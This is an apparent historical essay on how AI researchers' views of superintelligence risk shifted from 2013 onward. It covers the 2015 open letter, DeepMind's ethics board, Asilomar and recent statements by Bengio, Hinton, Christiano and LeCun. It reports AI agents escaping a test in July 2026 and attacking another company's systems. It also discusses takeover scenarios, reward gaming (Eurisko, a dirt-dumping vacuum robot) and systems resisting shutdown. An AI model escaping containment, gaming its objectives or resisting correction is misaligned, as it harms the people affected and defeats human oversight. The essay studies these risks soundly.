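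Before 2023, Bengio was not among the researchers who took the warning seriously. In a remark about precautions that Alexander quoted in 2015, LeCun cited Bengio's opinion that there was "quite a bit of time". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI and require its developers to show independent experts that it was safe. He also rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Legg had predicted in 2011 that an arms race might begin once mainstream researchers started to worry.

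Hinton described his change of mind in Toronto in November 2026, at a lecture series named after him. The reporter Shivaune Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the audience he and his colleagues had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He also said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, a view close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

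The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals of their own, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip", and he hoped that governments would intervene and lower it. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

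These are one expert's judgements, and Christiano gave no calculation behind them, but they show how far opinion has moved among the most worried researchers. In 2013 the most-cited AI researchers put the chance that human-level machines would ever lead to an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average. Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which is a broader outcome because people might survive it, but it covers only a year. He also said that AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". In 2015 Alexander wrote that both camps thought it idiotic to demand a ban on AI research, but the camps no longer agree on this.

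LeCun has moved much less. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun considers the constant warnings from AI companies destructive and thinks that people who work on safety usually "have an agenda to push". He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, and Park (2026) reported them in Korean in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that because AI improves gradually in many areas, a superhuman machine cannot suddenly appear and take over. Alexander had identified this disagreement about speed eleven years earlier.

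LeCun and Bengio now disagree even about what has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had acted "against instructions". LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed enclosures for the escape. Both are partly right, because the agents apparently kept their assigned goal but pursued it by means that nobody had authorised, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. LeCun's confidence depends on engineers building enclosures that hold, which engineers at one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to do in July.

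## What changed between 2013 and 2017?

In 2013 an AI researcher who worried publicly about superintelligence risked looking foolish. By early 2015 Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and many other leading researchers had signed the same open letter as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Judging by the dates, technical progress seems to have made the subject respectable, and a new charity and some famous people then seem to have turned private interest into public support. But the signatories agreed only that such research was worthwhile, not that a catastrophe was likely, and nobody stopped any work.

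| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and promises an ethics board |
| Early 2014 | Eric Horvitz proposes a hundred-year study of AI to Stanford, which accepts in June |
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish an article in *The Independent* |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk calls AI probably the biggest existential threat |
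| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference in Puerto Rico |
| 11 January 2015 | The institute's open letter appears |
| 15 January 2015 | Musk announces a gift of $10 million for research |
| 28 January 2015 | Bill Gates says that superintelligence concerns him |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |
| January 2017 | A conference at Asilomar agrees on 23 AI principles |

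### DeepMind's ethics board

Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, heard about the danger from Demis Hassabis, who was building AI at DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes Hassabis's visit to the SpaceX factory in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Soon afterwards he invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

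Elon Musk argued about the danger of superintelligence with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. When Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise money to prevent the sale, and spent an hour in a closet at a party in Los Angeles trying to talk Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, out of selling.

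Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, at a reported price of £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The Guardian reported three years later that the public had learned of the board only through a leak. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who had not taken part in the negotiations, told the newspaper that Google's offer had not been the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. If he was right, DeepMind's leaders accepted less money partly to get oversight, which is better evidence that they meant what they said about the danger than signing a letter would be.

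It is much less clear what they got in return. In January 2017 DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed. Hassabis had said a year earlier that the board existed and was "progressing very well", but that its members were still learning about the issues. Isaacson describes a "safety council" that Page agreed to create, with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk thought it worthless. The council may have been the same body as the board, or Google may have started again with different people.

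Bostrom defended the secrecy, telling The Guardian that for a board concerned with the long term, working well mattered more than working quickly. He also knew of no other small company that had persuaded a large buyer to accept such a mechanism. But a board can take its time without being secret. DeepMind's other ethics board, which covered its health projects, had publicly named members who could speak freely in public, while outsiders had to take the main board's usefulness on trust.

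Hassabis now wants an outside standards body with a mostly independent board to supervise AI companies, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the body's tests before deploying those models in the United States.

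### A film, a book and some famous names

The most prominent warning of spring 2014 was *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). It opened with a new Johnny Depp film and argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Much of the press coverage of 2012 had also begun with films, but this time the scientists chose the film themselves. Three of the four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists, and Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from forming a better computer than the brain.

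In their best-known comparison, Hawking and colleagues wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply reply that they would leave the lights on. The comparison shows why a long wait does not justify doing nothing, but it also assumes that the aliens are coming and that people know roughly when, which sceptics doubted in the case of superintelligence.

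Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July and became a *New York Times* best-seller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) credits him less with new ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had grown up on the margins of academic life. One of the book's examples is Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game. After 10,000 practice matches, it chose a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable, and won a national tournament. The other players insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. It did not understand what a ship was and did nothing outside the game, but it found ways of winning that the rules' writers had not wanted.

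Bostrom also feared that working out how to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one. He thought the brains of "the village idiot" and a genius were nearly identical, so the step from the first to the second might be short for a machine. Researchers could therefore see slow, unalarming progress until they were very close to superintelligence.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter, writing that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Kedmey wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms". The fuller quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) is more tentative. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI.

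Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Gates also expressed concern in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him about superintelligence. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He thought they would be intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later, and he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The Week's *Bill Gates* noted that Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk.

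Scientific American attributed the statements by Hawking, Musk and Gates to the influence of Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. That fits Hawking, who had just written an article with Tegmark, but Musk had been worried since he talked to Hassabis, who ran an AI company, in 2012. Gates said that he agreed with Musk. All three were repeating what a few specialists had told them or written.

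### What Bart Selman saw

Within the field, opinion had changed for a more technical reason. Bart Selman had co-chaired the 2009 panel, which thought outsiders' warnings were overhyped. About five years later, he wrote in a set of slides that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically. He did not say how large the fraction was or cite a survey.

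Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had started to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had written programs that could reason, search and plan but relied on something else to supply a description of their surroundings. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup if somebody gave it a list of the objects in the room and their positions, but no robot could reliably make that list from a camera. His example was Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, which he said drove around "blind".

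Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, all the older programs could use that information. Selman expected the combination of perception, learning and planning to be "a game changer". A narrow result such as labelling photographs could therefore reasonably change a researcher's view of the whole field.

The way perception improved was also unsettling. The core ideas behind the new networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than were available then. Many researchers had given up on them, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted the advance. He took it as evidence for Hans Moravec's view that hardware was the constraint on AI. Paul Allen had told Kurzweil that faster hardware was not enough without the right software, but some of that software had already existed for 25 years.

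Khatchadourian found similar surprise among other researchers. On ImageNet, a test in labelling photographs, the winning network of 2012 had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. By 2015 Google's network had reached 4.8 per cent, slightly better than people's 5 per cent. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network was only associating words with objects and did not understand what it saw.

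Tom Mitchell, who had also sat on the 2009 panel, told Khatchadourian that intelligence might consist of a million separate tricks that evolution had found, or of a couple of dozen general mechanisms. If it took a million tricks, machines were very far from having it, but computer vision had turned out not to need that many. Mitchell no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew.

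Selman still saw important gaps. One slide used the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" means the table, but in 2015 nobody knew how to give a machine that sort of common sense. All of this evidence is about how soon capable machines might arrive, and none of it shows that they will be hard to control.

### A letter that sceptics could sign

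Tegmark's institute raised the two questions with the same people. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that the institute's first conference, held in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January, brought together AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The meeting was private. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these people were not usually in the same room and that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but the participants listened to one another.

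They left with the text of an open letter, which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates to 11 January. It counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The number of signatories later passed 11,000. The prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include people with very different opinions about the danger: LeCun, Etzioni, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. At least five members of the 2009 panel signed, including both chairs. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks are not on this list, but it is only a selection.

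The letter is about 400 words long. It begins with AI's successes, moves on to the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming one. The words "superintelligence", "extinction" and "risk" do not appear in it. Its central request is for more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

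Hardly anyone could object to that, whatever they thought of Bostrom. Etzioni had argued a month earlier that intelligent machines would not have purposes of their own, and he had worked on safe software agents since 1994. LeCun had said that people should design precautions even against unlikely disasters. Both could sign without changing their minds, so their signatures do not show that they had. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in AAAI's magazine, lists ten authors, all AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Neither Bostrom nor any of the celebrities is among them.

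The danger does appear in a much longer document that went with the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It starts with short-term subjects such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into four problems:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, meaning that it provably meets its specification.
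- Validity asks whether they built the right system, meaning that meeting the specification does not have unwanted results.
- Security concerns deliberate interference by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference between verification and validity. Suppose it scores one point for every gram of dirt it picks up, and the floor holds 50 grams. Cleaning the floor once scores 50. If the robot then tips the dirt out and collects it again nine times, it scores 500, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass. The robot passes verification because it does exactly what its specification rewards, but it fails on validity because the designer should have rewarded a clean floor. Omohundro's chess robot has the same fault, but any engineer would recognise it in a vacuum cleaner, and this allowed the document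 to present the long-term problem as a harder version of an ordinary one.

Russell and colleagues discuss machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks only in the second half of the paper. There they cite Omohundro and Bostrom on why a system pursuing a goal might resist being switched off, and propose research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist. They argue for a modest investment without claiming that such machines are coming. In their view, it is enough that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. Insurers can work out a premium from records of past fires, but nobody had such records for superintelligence, so the argument could justify some spending but could not be used to work out how much.

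Russell and his co-authors describe their work as a natural continuation of the 2009 panel's. In support, they quote the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. They use an ellipsis to cut the end of the first quoted sentence, where the panel was equally sceptical about a large-scale loss of control. They also omit its suggestion that scientists should reassure the public. The panel did want more research, but it was much more comfortable than the quotation suggests.

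### Studying a danger that one thinks unlikely

Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, and Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, gave the clearest statement of the field's new position, though neither was alarmed. They published an early version of their argument, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), on 26 January, two weeks after the letter. The full version appeared that October in a leading computer science magazine. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) argued that computer scientists must investigate how people might lose control of intelligent machines, even if they think the danger is tiny and distant.

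Dietterich and Horvitz put five nearer risks first: bugs in AI software, cyberattacks, systems that carry out instructions too literally, accidents when control passes between a person and a machine, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They called the third the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. For example, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 miles an hour past pedestrians. They observed that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this problem, so the core of the long-term risk was already on their near-term list. They proposed that machines should work out what people intend and ask when unsure.

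Dietterich and Horvitz gave a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which the 2009 report had not. They thought it conflicted with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Some problems become harder extremely fast as they grow. If a puzzle with *n* pieces takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more pieces in the same time. A machine that keeps improving itself might therefore gain less and less. This is a serious argument for a slower explosion, but it applies most clearly to exact solutions of the hardest cases, and engineers usually settle for approximate solutions. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that self-improvement might still produce "significant jumps" in ability, and noted that nobody had studied the question formally.

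Horvitz also helped write the 2009 report, so comparing the two shows what had changed. In 2009 he and Selman relayed the suggestion that scientists tell the public about their "overall comfort". In 2015 he wanted "an open, two-way channel" with the public, and safety practices if research found a significant risk. His estimate of the danger had hardly changed, but he no longer thought that a low estimate settled the matter.

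Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford followed the same approach. His 2014 memo outlining the study listed 18 topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind, with loss of control fourteenth. He wrote that people's anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might show the feared outcomes to be impossible. He also worried that premature anxiety could slow or stop valuable research, and expected that delays in deploying useful AI would do more harm than the things people feared. A committee would commission a report every five years, so the study, unlike the 2009 panel, would not depend on one weekend or one president.

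### Progress, fame or money?

Several researchers started to take the warnings more seriously before celebrities spoke out, as we would expect if technical progress caused the shift. Russell chaired his conference panel on success in AI in August 2013, and Horvitz went to Stanford in early 2014, both before Hawking's article appeared in May 2014. Selman, Mitchell and Russell all pointed to results that had surprised them. Progress explains why these later researchers became concerned, but not why the first did, since Omohundro and Legg gave their warnings before deep learning took off.

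Progress in AI does not fully explain the change in researchers' views. It seems to have persuaded many of them that the subject was no longer silly, but not that the danger was near. Even among the researchers closest to the progress, LeCun and Ng were the press's favourite sceptics, and Hinton and Bengio did not become alarmed until about 2023. The median forecast for human-level AI was also later in Katja Grace's 2016 survey than in the poll of 2012–13, though her questions set a higher standard.

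The fame of Musk and Hawking explains why the public debate grew. Most of the sceptics' published objections date from after the two men spoke, and Dietterich and Horvitz open their article by mentioning the "luminaries". Famous supporters could prompt a reporter to telephone Selman, but they could not improve machine vision. In 2009 the panel had also counted it against the warnings that they came from outside the field, so more warnings from Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a car maker, should, if anything, have made researchers more dismissive. Some did react that way. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian thought the polarised atmosphere made it hard for anyone to take a public position in the middle.

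Musk announced his $10 million gift too late for it to explain why people signed the letter, though some may have guessed it was coming, since he had been at the meeting. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, dates the announcement to 15 January, four days after the letter appeared. The gift mattered a great deal afterwards. It was more than seven times what the Singularity Institute had spent in 2012, and applications opened within a week. Khatchadourian noted that researchers applied for the money instead of mocking the donor. Once scientists could win grants for AI safety work, they were no longer seen as cranks for doing it.

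Unlike Musk, the institute held a meeting and drafted a letter that let people who had been changing their minds separately say so in the same week, with much less risk to each person's reputation. Huw Price had hoped the Cambridge centre would do this.

Bostrom's book also helped cause the change by giving researchers a careful version of the argument to read. Its friendly reception helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind. But most researchers who had become interested were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars, and Bostrom told Khatchadourian he still feared that such concerns would "swallow up" the longer-term ones. A letter that people could sign for different reasons made that more likely.

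### Was this another 1975?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its next large conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. From a long list of proposed principles, the participants kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. These include cooperation between teams building AI, so that they do not cut corners on safety, and strict control of systems that improve themselves. Another principle is that there is no consensus on how capable AI might become and that people should avoid assuming an upper limit, in contrast to the "low likelihood" that the 2009 panel had wanted scientists to explain.

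Apart from the location, this had little in common with the 1975 meeting. The biologists had stopped specific experiments before they met, and the agency that funded their work turned their conclusions into rules. The AI principles didn't identify any experiments to stop or any body to check compliance. Selman had noted the difficulty in his slides, writing that more researchers thought human-level AI was approaching but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He suggested starting with safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second AI to monitor the first.

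Some of the people most worried about the danger had meanwhile decided to build the technology themselves. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to counter Google's dominance. According to Isaacson, they had concluded over dinner that many competing systems would be safer than a few controlled by large companies. Their plan added another laboratory to the race that, under the principles, everyone was supposed to avoid.

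In 2024, Blue and Hogan made a more basic complaint about the 1975 model, that it relies on invited experts meeting in private. Experts who define a problem this way are likely to define it as one that experts can solve. The complaint fits Puerto Rico. Tegmark chose the guests and kept the meeting private, and Galef's description of the guests mentions nobody representing workers or the general public.

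Tegmark's decision to exclude reporters is defensible. He needed people who distrusted one another to talk frankly, and after months of headlines about killer robots they would have been more guarded in front of the press. The guests were also not making decisions on other people's behalf, since the letter was public, anyone could sign it, and its only request was for research. This defence is weaker for the 2017 principles, one of which is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, because a hundred or so specialists have no special authority on what a machine should be for, even if they can say a good deal about whether it will obey its designers.

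Later appeals were for much more than research. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company did so. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed it, as did Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies went on building more capable models. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". By the institute's count, that appeal now has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter.
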